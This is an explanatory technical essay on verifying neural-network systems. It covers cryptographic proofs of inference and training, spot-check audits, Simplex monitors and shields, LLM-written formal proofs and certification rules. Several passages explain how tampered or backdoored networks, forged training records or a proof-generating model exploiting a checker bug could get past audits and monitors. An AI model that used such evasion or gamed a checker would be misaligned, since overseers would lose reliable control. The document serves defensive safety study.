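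Other figures deserve more caution. Xia and colleagues list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, slightly more than Sable's 44. That figure comes from the company's blog, and according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks alpha results. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 on graphics processors, but calls this a projection from tests of smaller networks on ordinary processors.

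Proofs are slow partly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the weights. AI chips are also poorly suited to the arithmetic, because they are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that no single step dominated in all of them, so a chip that speeds up one step may not help much overall.

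Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its behaviour. Sable's proofs cover an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, which agrees with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. The conversion lowered two Qwen3 models' scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. A developer who tested the original for safety would still have to repeat the tests on the integer version, because the proof applies to that version.

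### Too slow for a control loop

The cart-pole controller described earlier acts every 0.02 seconds, and VerticalCAS issues an advisory every second. Sable's proof would arrive a minute and a half later. Faster proving alone wouldn't solve this, because checking Sable's proof takes another 19 seconds on one processor core, and checking FlashProve's takes about 21. An actuator that can't wait has to act on an unproved output, so the system is tamper-evident at best.

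Small controllers rarely need a cryptographic proof because a second processor can repeat the whole calculation before the system acts on the result. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes microseconds. For these controllers, a proof is useful only if the weights must stay secret from whoever checks the calculation.

Proofs are more practical for decisions that can wait and for investigations. A hospital could wait two minutes for proof that the agreed model recommended a change of treatment, and an accident investigator could demand proofs for the last outputs before a crash. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a session with a coding assistant in about 100 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds.

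### Re-running a sample

If an auditor has access to the model, the simplest check is to run some of the requests again. The operator first commits to a record of all requests and outputs, and the auditor then picks k of them at random. If the operator has altered at least a share s of the outputs (A), the auditor re-runs at least one altered output with probability at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

(P). This assumes that the record is complete, the operator couldn't predict the sample, and the auditor can tell an altered output from an honest one (T).

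With 300 checks, an operator who alters 1% of outputs escapes detection only about 5% of the time. Such spot checks work well against a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. But an attacker who wants to cause one crash may need to alter only one output in a million, and 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

The rounding differences described earlier can keep an honest re-run from matching the original. In a language model, a small difference can change one token and therefore every token after it. The auditor can avoid this divergence by feeding the recorded text through the model in a single pass and comparing the scores at each position. The scores may still differ slightly, so the auditor has to either allow a tolerance or remove the source of the differences.

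Solberg describes TOPLOC, which takes the first approach. The server records compact hashes of the network's internal values, and an auditor with the model can check them for an approximate match. This requires far less work than a proof, but the evidence is statistical, and an attacker may be able to hide a change within the tolerance. Xia and colleagues describe systems that take the second approach and make the arithmetic reproducible. Several providers run the same request, and a referee settles any disagreement, so the client needs only one provider to be honest.

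*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, is an attempt to prove the outputs of ordinary floating-point models without converting the models to integers. In calibration tests on five models, its checks rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.6 per million blocks. If a proof covered 10,000 blocks and errors were independent, up to 1.6% of honest proofs could fail. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

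False alarms are especially awkward between rivals. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a system for checking AI agreements between hostile states. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic, and inspectors later choose random parts of the record to be re-run in a sealed facility. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Treating every mismatch as a violation would make the agreement collapse, but accepting every excuse would let cheats use one too. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the usual causes of false alarms first and agree on how to investigate the rest. He keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

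### Replaying parts of a training run

Proving how a model was trained is harder because training repeats the calculation many thousands of times. Two correctly performed runs that start from different random weights also produce different models, so an auditor can't simply retrain the model and compare.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which relies on short stretches of a training run being repeatable. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the saved weights. The method was meant to ensure that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

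Later attacks disproved that. Someone who has stolen a finished model can invent a series of checkpoints leading to it, then make tiny changes to the training examples until replaying the training from each checkpoint ends close enough to the next. This forgery can take less computation than honest training because the replayed results only have to fall within the verifier's tolerance. Szyller lists the trick, which borrows the method behind adversarial examples, among the weaknesses of proof-of-learning.

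Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, return to replay with stricter record-keeping. The trainer first publishes the dataset, network design and settings. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to that pass's checkpoints, and only then does a random draw decide which stretches to replay. The auditor measures the error in each stretch as

error = ‖replayed end − saved end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

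The value is near 0 for a stretch of training that was run as reported, and 1 for a stretch that the trainer never ran, with the same weights saved at both ends. The auditor sets the tolerance by replaying parts of their own training run.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, replaying ten stretches of 50 steps from each run. The method caught every run in which the trainer had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two. Runs that the trainer had partly made up were harder to catch:

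| Share of the run made up | Expected to pass, at most | Passed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the excess over the expected limit in the first row was due to chance in which stretches the auditor picked. But one run passed even though the auditor replayed a partly invented stretch. The trainer had actually run 35 of the stretch's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, below that network's tolerance of 0.65. Such a loose tolerance also leaves room for subtle tampering.

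SciCheck also compares statistics of the gradients with those from the auditor's own run. This can expose sign-flipping without a replay, but an invented record that copies genuine statistics looks honest. Using these statistics alone, the best detector ranked an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

A safety engineer would worry more about someone who tampers with a single stretch of training to plant a backdoor. The auditor would replay that stretch in only 1.5% to 12% of cases. The published design also doesn't check that the stretches join up into one run ending at the submitted model, though Nguyen and colleagues explain how to add this check. They didn't test the design against forgers who create records to survive a replay, as the attackers who broke proof-of-learning did. The whole process takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as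 much computing as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor trains a network too.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can cover every training step instead of a sample. If the trainer departs in any way from the stated procedure, data or starting weights (A), the proof will fail verification except with negligible probability (P). This holds if the cryptography is sound, the commitments fix the intended data and starting weights, and the trainer can't influence the random numbers (T). The last condition rules out tricks like the cosine backdoor.

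Proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of inference. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months. It also cites a method for proving that training protected people's privacy, which takes around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) deals with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees instead of training a neural network.

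Proving fine-tuning is more manageable if the trainer freezes the large model and adjusts only a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps on the largest model would take about three days. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run, but the size of the model it was tested on is not reported.

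Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs instead of proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate a proving time of 131 seconds by adding up measurements of the main operations. The proof guarantees the score only on the test texts, so a backdoor would go unnoticed if its trigger doesn't appear in those texts.

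### A correct computation can still be unsafe

All these methods show that someone carried out a stated computation. A valid proof of the valve network's output wouldn't stop the valve from suddenly opening at 0.501, and neither would a valid signature on the network's file. The proof would also be valid whether the temperature reading was true or false.

The same applies to training data. A commitment prevents anyone from changing the dataset later, but if the dataset already contained 250 poisoned documents, they become part of the stated computation. SciCheck detected corrupted data in its tests because the trainer had departed from the published dataset. If the published dataset had contained the same errors, the replay would have matched. Szyller's phrase for this problem in trusted hardware, "garbage in, attested garbage out", also applies to cryptographic proofs.

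A safety proof has to come from elsewhere, but cryptography can help connect it to the model in use. Because a verifier's check is a computation, a supplier could prove in zero knowledge that a secret network satisfies a published specification. *Certified but Private* (2026) addresses proofs of this kind. If the safety proof and the proof of each output use the same commitment, a customer can check that the network that ran has the proved property without seeing its weights.

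## Safety guarantees built outside the network

A developer who can't prove anything about a large network can still limit the effects of its output. The developer puts a small component between the network and the machine, proves that component correct, and has it override the network when the machine gets close to danger. The proof doesn't have to involve the network.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An untrusted controller, which can be arbitrarily large and opaque, runs the machine most of the time. A backup controller is simple enough to prove safe but may do the job badly. A monitor reads the machine's state and hands control to the backup when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this design as the last layer of its plan for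 self-driving vehicles and drones that rely on large pretrained models.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch. The backup can recover the machine only from certain states (a controller that balances a pole can't recover one that is already horizontal). The monitor has to switch while the machine is still in one of those states, and early enough that the untrusted controller can't push it out of them before the next check. If the backup is a small network, the closed-loop proofs described earlier can establish which states are recoverable.

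### A monitor that brakes

Suppose a neural network drives a car, and the backup is simply full braking. The car moves at speed v, its brakes slow it by at least a, and the reaction time t covers both the wait for the monitor's next check and the delay before the brakes bite. An obvious rule is to brake whenever

vt + v²/(2a) > gap

where the gap is the distance to a stationary obstacle ahead. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 8 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, the car needs 10 metres to react and 25 to brake, or 35 in all.

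This rule fails against a tampered network because it assumes the car will hold its speed during the reaction time, and a tampered network can make the car accelerate. At a gap of 36 metres, the monitor doesn't intervene. If a backdoor then commands full throttle, the car accelerates at 3 m/s². By the time the brakes engage, it has covered 10.4 metres and reached 21.5 m/s, so it needs another 28.9 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h.

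The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give. If b is the greatest acceleration the motor can produce, the corrected rule is to brake whenever

vt + bt²/2 + (v + bt)²/(2a) > gap

which comes to 39.3 metres at 20 m/s. The proof takes only a few lines. If the car passes a check, it has room to stop even if the network accelerates as hard as it can until the brakes bite. At the next check the car either passes again, and the same argument covers the following interval, or fails, and the monitor applies the brakes with enough room left because of the earlier pass. A car that passes its first check therefore never reaches the obstacle.

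The car stops before a stationary obstacle ahead (P) whatever command the network gives, and for whatever reason (A). This guarantee assumes that the sensors never overstate the gap or understate the speed, that the motor and brakes perform within the stated limits, and that the monitor runs unaltered and has final control over both (T). It doesn't depend on the network's size. Although a car driven by a random number generator would brake most of the time, the guarantee would hold for it just as it would for a car driven by a model with 400 billion weights.

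### Tampering that gets past the monitor

| What the attacker changes | Does the car still stop in time? |
|---|---|
| Training data, weights or the network's outputs | Yes |
| The camera image | Yes, if the monitor measures the gap with another sensor |
| The measured gap, to more than its true value | No |
| The measured gap, to less than its true value | Yes, but it may also brake for nothing |
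| The monitor's code or constants | No |
| The brakes, or the commands sent to them | No |

Poisoning, hidden triggers and bit flips in the network's weights are hard to rule out by analysing the network itself, but they cannot violate this one property. The attacker's best target is now the distance sensor. If the true gap is 30 metres and a false radar echo makes it look like 45, the monitor does not trigger braking. If ordinary sensor error never exceeds 2 metres, the monitor can allow for it by subtracting 2 metres from every reading, but an attacker can cause a larger error.

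A second sensor of a different type makes it harder to cause a collision, because if the monitor always uses the shorter of the two distance readings, an attacker has to fool both sensors. But fooling either one is now enough to make the car brake, and stopping suddenly in the fast lane is dangerous too. Without a third sensor to outvote a false reading, the designer can make one kind of attack harder only by making the other easier.

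The monitor's memory needs as much protection as the network's. If its program stores *a* as a 32-bit floating-point number, one flipped bit can turn 8 into 16, and the distance it calculates at 20 m/s falls from 39.3 metres to 24.8. The monitor also has to run on separate hardware, because an attacker who takes over the network's host computer, as in GPUThor, could otherwise rewrite both. The monitor is tiny, so hashing it before every check or running three copies on three chips adds little overhead.

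A physical assumption can fail without any tampering. On a wet road, the brakes might manage only 4 m/s². The monitor would let the car continue with a gap of 40 metres when it could need 68 to stop, and the car would collide at about 54 km/h.

The guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles ahead. A tampered network could still steer towards a cyclist approaching from the side or make the car stop repeatedly on a motorway. Preventing each further harm requires its own rule, and the rules may conflict.

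Some systems cannot be made safe by stopping. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be a complete flight controller with its own proof. An insulin pump can prevent an overdose by cutting off the insulin, but the patient's blood sugar rises dangerously if the insulin stays off for long. The monitor would have to bound the risks of both too much and too little insulin, using a model of the patient's metabolism instead of the car's simple equations of motion.

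The monitor is also limited by what it can measure. Laser or radar measures distance fairly directly, but another neural network has to infer from an image whether an object is a pedestrian. T then includes that network if the monitor relies on its answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the scene description that later components use. They want each perception component to have a written contract that states the conditions it needs and the limits on its output, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This handles fog or a dirty lens better than it handles an attacker, who may be able to make the component give a confident wrong answer.

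### Correcting one action at a time

Shielding is a finer-grained version of the same idea. A shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces it only if it could lead to a state from which the car can't recover. For example, the car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a gap of 38 metres. If it accelerated at full throttle for the next half-second and then braked, it would need 39.3 metres to stop, so the shield blocks that action. If it held its speed for the half-second before braking, it would need only 35 metres, so the shield can allow that, whereas the Simplex monitor would have braked immediately.

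Corsi and colleagues point out that checking every action adds computation time, and that searching for a safe substitute can be too slow for a fast control loop when actions are continuous and there are several constraints. The substitute may also be a poor choice for the task. For example, a robot that always replaces "forward" with "turn left" near a wall will avoid hitting the wall but may never reach the door it is heading for.

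FEARL reduces the number of checks by verifying in advance where the shield isn't needed. A large model interprets the camera image and the instructions, and a safety module of 64 neurons chooses the action. Before the robot moves, the verifier ε-ProVe maps the part of the module's input space in which its actions satisfy the safety rules. When an input falls in that part, the robot carries out the action directly. Otherwise, the shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

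Corsi and colleagues tested this in simulation on a two-dimensional toy task, a wheeled indoor robot, and a four-legged outdoor robot. For the indoor robot, they tried a custom-built controller and SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and language into robot actions.

| Task | Input space certified | Verification time | Success, without → with shield | Violations, without → with shield | Actions replaced |
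|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. That is fair for three of the four rows, but with SmolVLA, replacing about one action in 90 lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points.

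The controller then ran the indoor task on a physical robot without retraining. It reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided. With the shield off, it succeeded just as often but collided in five of 18 episodes (27.8%). So the shield was useful, although 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of around 15%.

The certificate is weaker against an attacker than these results suggest. In the simulated tasks, ε-ProVe aimed to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified space is unsafe. That may be tolerable if the controller has not been tampered with. But a tampered controller chooses some of the safety module's inputs, and it could search for values in the unsafe part of the certified space, where the shield does not run. An operator worried about tampering should run the shield on every action and accept the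 delay, or use a verifier that never certifies unsafe space.

The distance sensor could also miss a narrow obstacle, such as a chair leg. It sends out 11 rays over a half-circle, and if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre.

### Ordinary code becomes cheaper to prove

Monitors, shields and the software that carries commands to the brakes are ordinary programs. People have known for decades how to prove such programs correct, but it took so much work that they rarely did. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

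Language models can now write much of this material. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit them well because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again, however much nonsense it produces. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a matter of weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, worked on cryptographic code in actual use. Their tools translate the program from Rust into Lean, and AI provers complete proofs that it matches a mathematical definition of what it should compute. This makes the translator part of the trusted base.

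The largest effort so far appeared in October 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

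The starting point was fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. All 123 libraries already had fuzz tests through Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Claude turned each test into a theorem that the software won't crash on any input up to a certain size. It then wrote the proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked it. The work covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

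For every input under 64 MB (A), the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (P). This holds if the processor and operating system behave like the models of RISC-V and Linux in the proof, the program runs as a single thread with the fixed amount of memory assumed, and Rocq's kernel is sound (T). Because the proofs concern the compiled program, T doesn't include the compiler. For the same reason, the proofs don't cover the same library compiled for a different type of processor.

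Tests had missed some of the faults because they occur only under unusual conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions a bug in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which random testing would rarely try. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote proofs for the repaired versions.

Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the targets that Claude couldn't prove. It is also releasing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check them. This matters because Anthropic makes the model that wrote the proofs.

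### What these proofs leave to trust

A program can satisfy all these no-crash theorems and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the car's monitor stores speed in centimetres per second and squares it in a 16-bit number, which can't hold anything above 65,535. At 21.5 m/s the square should be 4,622,500, but it wraps round to 34,980. The program then calculates a braking distance of 22 centimetres instead of 28.9 metres, so it keeps running but fails to brake.

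Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies errors of this type, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four open-source projects that contained 21 known bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found eight of them when it attempted informal proofs of correctness. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, it found all 21. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, but that wouldn't explain why it found 13 more when given the rule.

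The rule for the car's monitor is the inequality given earlier, and trying to prove that the program applies the brakes whenever that inequality holds would immediately expose the 16-bit error. *log who watches the watchers* describes a proof of this stronger kind for a compression library. Its main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. This is much more useful to the library's users than a proof that the program can't crash.

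Help Net Security reports that, in a separate round of testing, Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws in components that other guarantees depend on. One flaw could have let unverified firmware run in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that authenticates the software the chip loads. Others were in the Rust compiler and in the program that checks small pieces of code before the Linux kernel runs them.

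Proof checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an invalid proof of the theorem that is only a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and has since been patched. Invalid proofs rarely get past a checker, and Kleppmann had called it virtually impossible, but a model that generates proofs until the checker accepts one may exploit a bug without anyone intending it.

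Using several checkers reduces this risk. When the Lean community examined a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, it ran several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The community also exported the proof to a format that can't run code, in case the original files contained something malicious. The supplier of a safety-critical monitor could do the same at little cost.

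### The dispute over proving whole systems

If proofs are becoming easier to produce, they could cover more than the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of assurance for whole AI systems, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Their verifier would have to prove that everything the system does meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of its surroundings, called the world model. The braking car is a small example. Its world model consists of a stationary obstacle and the limits on the motor, brakes and sensors.

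Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that can do most of what people can). They propose that AI systems write programs along with proofs that the programs meet human requirements. Simple checkers would verify the proofs, and hardware would be built to run only programs that pass. Their strongest argument is that even a highly intelligent AI cannot do something mathematically impossible. Training and testing offer no comparable assurance against a system cleverer than its testers.

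Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the harm people worry about happens in the physical world. He doubts that anyone can model that world well enough to connect the two, and he notes that no deployed AI system has the kind of guarantee the advocates describe.

The point about symbols is correct, and the advocates mostly accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues make the guarantee relative to a world model, and they allow it to be a bound on probability when certainty isn't possible. They could fairly add that engineers also design bridges using calculations about an idealised bridge. To write a proof, someone must at least state the assumptions, which others can then test. The comparison with bridges fails when there is an attacker, though, because an attacker will look for the weakest assumption, as the researchers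 behind Rowhammer and TEE.fail did with memory chips and trusted hardware.

The advocates' best reply on modelling is that the model can be inaccurate as long as the behaviour it allows includes what really happens. The braking proof represents the physics of tyres and asphalt only as a minimum rate of deceleration, so it covers any road where the car slows at least that fast. The system can also compare the model with its sensor readings and switch to a safe state when they disagree.

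That reply works, but more cautious assumptions quickly restrict what the system can do, and a model loose enough to be certainly true may allow it to do almost nothing. To cover black ice as well, the car's designer might lower a to 1 m/s². At 72 km/h the car would then need about 240 metres of clear road at all times, so it would hardly ever reach that speed in ordinary traffic.

For the car, a designer can avoid this problem by measuring the road's grip, but for other questions no such measurement exists. Whether a new DNA sequence could be dangerous, for example, depends on how it behaves in living cells and in a population, and nobody has useful limits on that. A proof could show that a machine that prints DNA to order never prints a sequence on a forbidden list, or never prints any sequence without an approval signed by a qualified biologist. Those guarantees would be valuable, but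 whoever wrote the list or signed the approval would still have to judge the danger. Dickson is right about problems of this sort, which include many of the catastrophes that motivate Tegmark and Omohundro.

His remark about deployment also still holds, if it refers to AI acting in open surroundings. The nearest things to a counterexample are the small controllers in closed-loop competitions and Corsi and colleagues' robot, with its 18 episodes in one indoor space. Anthropic's 239 proofs don't change this, since their world model contains a processor and an operating system, which people designed to follow written rules. But the proofs do undermine the view that writing proofs will always take too much work. Until recently, that work was the main obstacle to verifying the software around a network, and it is now much smaller.

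The claim that provable safety is the "only path" has the least support. A guard needs a quantity it can measure, a limit on that quantity, and a safe action to fall back on. A guard on a car approaching an obstacle has all three, but a guard on a chatbot that gradually talks somebody into harming themselves has no such quantity or limit. Ending the conversation may be a safe action, but no monitor can prove when to take it.

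## What certification rules accept as evidence

Before a learned component may brake a car or open a relief valve, a regulator or an independent assessor has to accept the evidence that it is safe. For ordinary software, engineers break the system's requirements down until each piece of code has its own, then show that the code meets them. Formal proof can already be used in this process. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) note that two safety standards recommend formal methods: IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for the process industry. They also cite DO-333, which supplements DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and explains how to use formal methods at every stage of development.

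A trained network doesn't fit this process. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), engineers usually can't write a complete specification for the network, and even if they could, training wouldn't guarantee that the network meets it. Each sector has had to look for other evidence, and none of the rules below requires a formal proof about a neural network:

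| Sector | Main rules for learned components | Deliberate tampering | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | EASA's guidance and proposed specifications | Partly included, with separate security rules | Optional |
| Process industry | None for protection systems | Separate security assessment | Recommended for conventional programs |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Separate security rules | Recommended for high-risk uses |
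| Medical devices (US) | FDA guidance | Part of the application for approval | Not required |
| High-risk AI (EU) | AI Act, Article 15 | Named explicitly | Not mentioned |

### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, calls its approach learning assurance. It shifts attention from the code to the training data and the learning process (Aviation Today, 2021). Developers usually picture their work as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's W-shaped version adds steps in the middle for preparing the data, training the model and checking the result.

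The developer's main task is to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs adequately on operational data absent from its training data. Like a failure rate estimated from testing, this claim covers inputs as they normally occur, not inputs chosen by an attacker.

In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities what evidence it expects. Developers should show that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, using requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and data quality controls. EASA also suggests asking applicants how they protected their datasets and how they will detect cyber threats after deployment. These questions address tampering, but EASA's account doesn't set a minimum strength of attack that the system must withstand.

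The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system may be used, such as a range of altitudes or types of weather. EASA applies the same idea to each learned part. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this narrower domain crucial to the developer's argument. For ACAS Xu, it could consist of a range for each of the five inputs. A verifier can use those ranges directly as its precondition, and a monitor can reject any reading outside them. For a camera, "daylight, no heavy rain" is also a domain, but it doesn't define a set of pictures. A photograph of a runway sign taken at noon still falls within that domain if an attacker has put a sticker on the sign.

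Frozen weights matter because the evidence applies to only one version of the model. EASA's 2024 guidance assumes that training ends before approval and that the weights then stay fixed. Configuration control, the record of which version of each part the regulator approved, can then include a hash of the weights file. A model that kept learning in flight would need new evidence after every update, and an attacker could poison it through its sensors.

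EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in their 2023 report ForMuLA. Their example was a network that estimates how much service life a mechanical bearing has left. Formal tools can check, for instance, that a small disturbance in the sensor readings changes the estimate only slightly, and that signs of greater wear never increase it. The report treats such proofs as one possible way to meet learning-assurance objectives. Werner notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use.

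SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) to describe the development process in more detail. EASA's September 2026 account lists the agency's own guidance, rulemaking and research but doesn't mention the joint standard, so it gives applicants no reason to treat the standard as an accepted route to approval.

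The rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that make decisions under human oversight (Level 2). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

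In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August. A drone that used ACAS Xu to avoid collisions without a pilot's intervention would probably belong to Level 3, where the rules are least developed, even though the ACAS Xu networks have the most complete proofs.

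If an organisation uses an AI tool to produce evidence and relies on the output without checking it, EASA wants the tool to be qualified, meaning shown to be dependable enough for the job. Qualification may be unnecessary if the organisation fully and independently verifies the output. A language model that writes proofs that a small program then checks seems to fit this exemption, but one that decides whether a test has passed would not.

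### The process industry and a network at CERN

Fink and colleagues point out that the IEC 61511 standard doesn't consider neural networks in a plant's protection systems, which it calls safety instrumented systems. An assessor therefore has no criteria for approving a network in that role. A company can still use a network for ordinary control if a conventional protection system backs it up. The standard also requires a security risk assessment of the protection system, but that requirement was written for conventional equipment.

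A small example from CERN shows what evidence for a learned industrial controller could look like. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) examines a trial version of a network for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. The network runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. It uses three temperatures to choose a fan speed and one of three modes. In ventilation mode the tower sprays the hot water and runs the fan, in showering mode it sprays without the fan, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons each and imitates an optimisation program that needs too much memory and computing power for a PLC.

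The table compares the running times of three tools, in seconds. PLCverif translates the PLC program itself into a form that a general software checker can analyse, Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and nnenum is a neural network verifier. Where a row covers several queries, the time is an average. A dash means that the tool couldn't check the property.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
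|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input selects each mode | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Yes, as intended |
| Some input produces each range of fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Yes, as intended |
| Fan runs at 60–100% in ventilation mode | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | Yes |
| Higher temperatures don't end ventilation mode | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
| Mode scores never overflow to a negative number | 11 | – | – | No |
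| Small input changes don't change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | Yes |

For the first two rows, the tools searched for a counterexample to "no input ever does this", so finding one showed that the network can use all its modes and fan speeds. The last row isn't necessarily a fault either. Any controller with several modes has readings at which a small change makes it switch, and the counterexamples show the engineer where those boundaries are. The third and fourth rows show behaviour the engineers didn't want. The overflow property is the only one listed that the study proved.

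To use nnenum, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to convert the weights by hand, leave out the final function that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output. After the split, nnenum could no longer check properties that involve both the mode and the fan speed. PLCverif was thousands of times slower on some properties, but it analysed the program that would actually run, which avoids the conversion errors described earlier.

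A fourth method was to test every possible input. The temperatures have one decimal place and limited ranges, which leaves 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Testing all of them took 288 seconds and checked all the properties at once. For this network, exhaustive testing is as conclusive as a proof, and the results still hold if an attacker sends false temperatures within those ranges. But a fourth sensor with 100 possible readings would increase the time to eight hours, and a fifth such sensor would increase it to 33 days.

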